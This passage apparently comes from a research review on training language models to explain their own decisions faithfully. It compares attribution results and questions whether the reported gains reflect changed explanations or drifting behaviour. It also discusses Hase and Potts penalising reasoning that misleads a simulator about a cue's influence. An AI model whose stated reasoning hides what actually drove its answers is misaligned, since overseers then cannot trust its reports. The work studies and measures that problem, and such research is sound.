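| Llama 3.2-3B, layer integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |

For the larger model with LIME, about 85% of the gain remains when the original model supplies the answers, so most of the improvement seems to come from the explanations. In the other three rows, only 6% to 11% remains. The results are better on science questions, where between 28% and all of the gain remains.

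The rest of the gain did not necessarily come from changed behaviour. When one model supplies the answer and another the explanation, their attributions may match poorly just because the models' parameters differ. The attributions for an explanation can also change while its wording stays the same. A cleaner test would give the trained model's explanations to the original model and use that model to calculate both sets of attributions, so that any improvement would have to come from the text.

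Cheah and colleagues' results can't distinguish between the two possibilities. The researchers trained the model only on the text of its explanations, but the same parameters produce its decisions, so training can change those too. The labels for which edits were influential came from the model before training. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards those old labels, and they did not measure the drift.

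The paper is also unclear about which model's decisions it used to evaluate the trained models. One passage refers to the trained model's current decisions, and another refers to the original model's. If the paper used the original model's decisions, a high score shows that the trained model can describe how the original model decided, but the trained model may now decide differently.

Hase and Potts tried to keep the model's behaviour fixed. They also trained it on its own answers to the questions without cues, so that those answers would stay the same. They penalised reasoning that misled the simulator about a cue's influence, but didn't penalise the model for following the cue. This makes it more likely that the 35-point gain came from changes in the reasoning. A direct check would compare how often each cue changed the model's answer before and after training. If that rate stayed the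 same while the model's reasoning mentioned the cue's influence more often, the reasoning must have changed to match the behaviour more closely.
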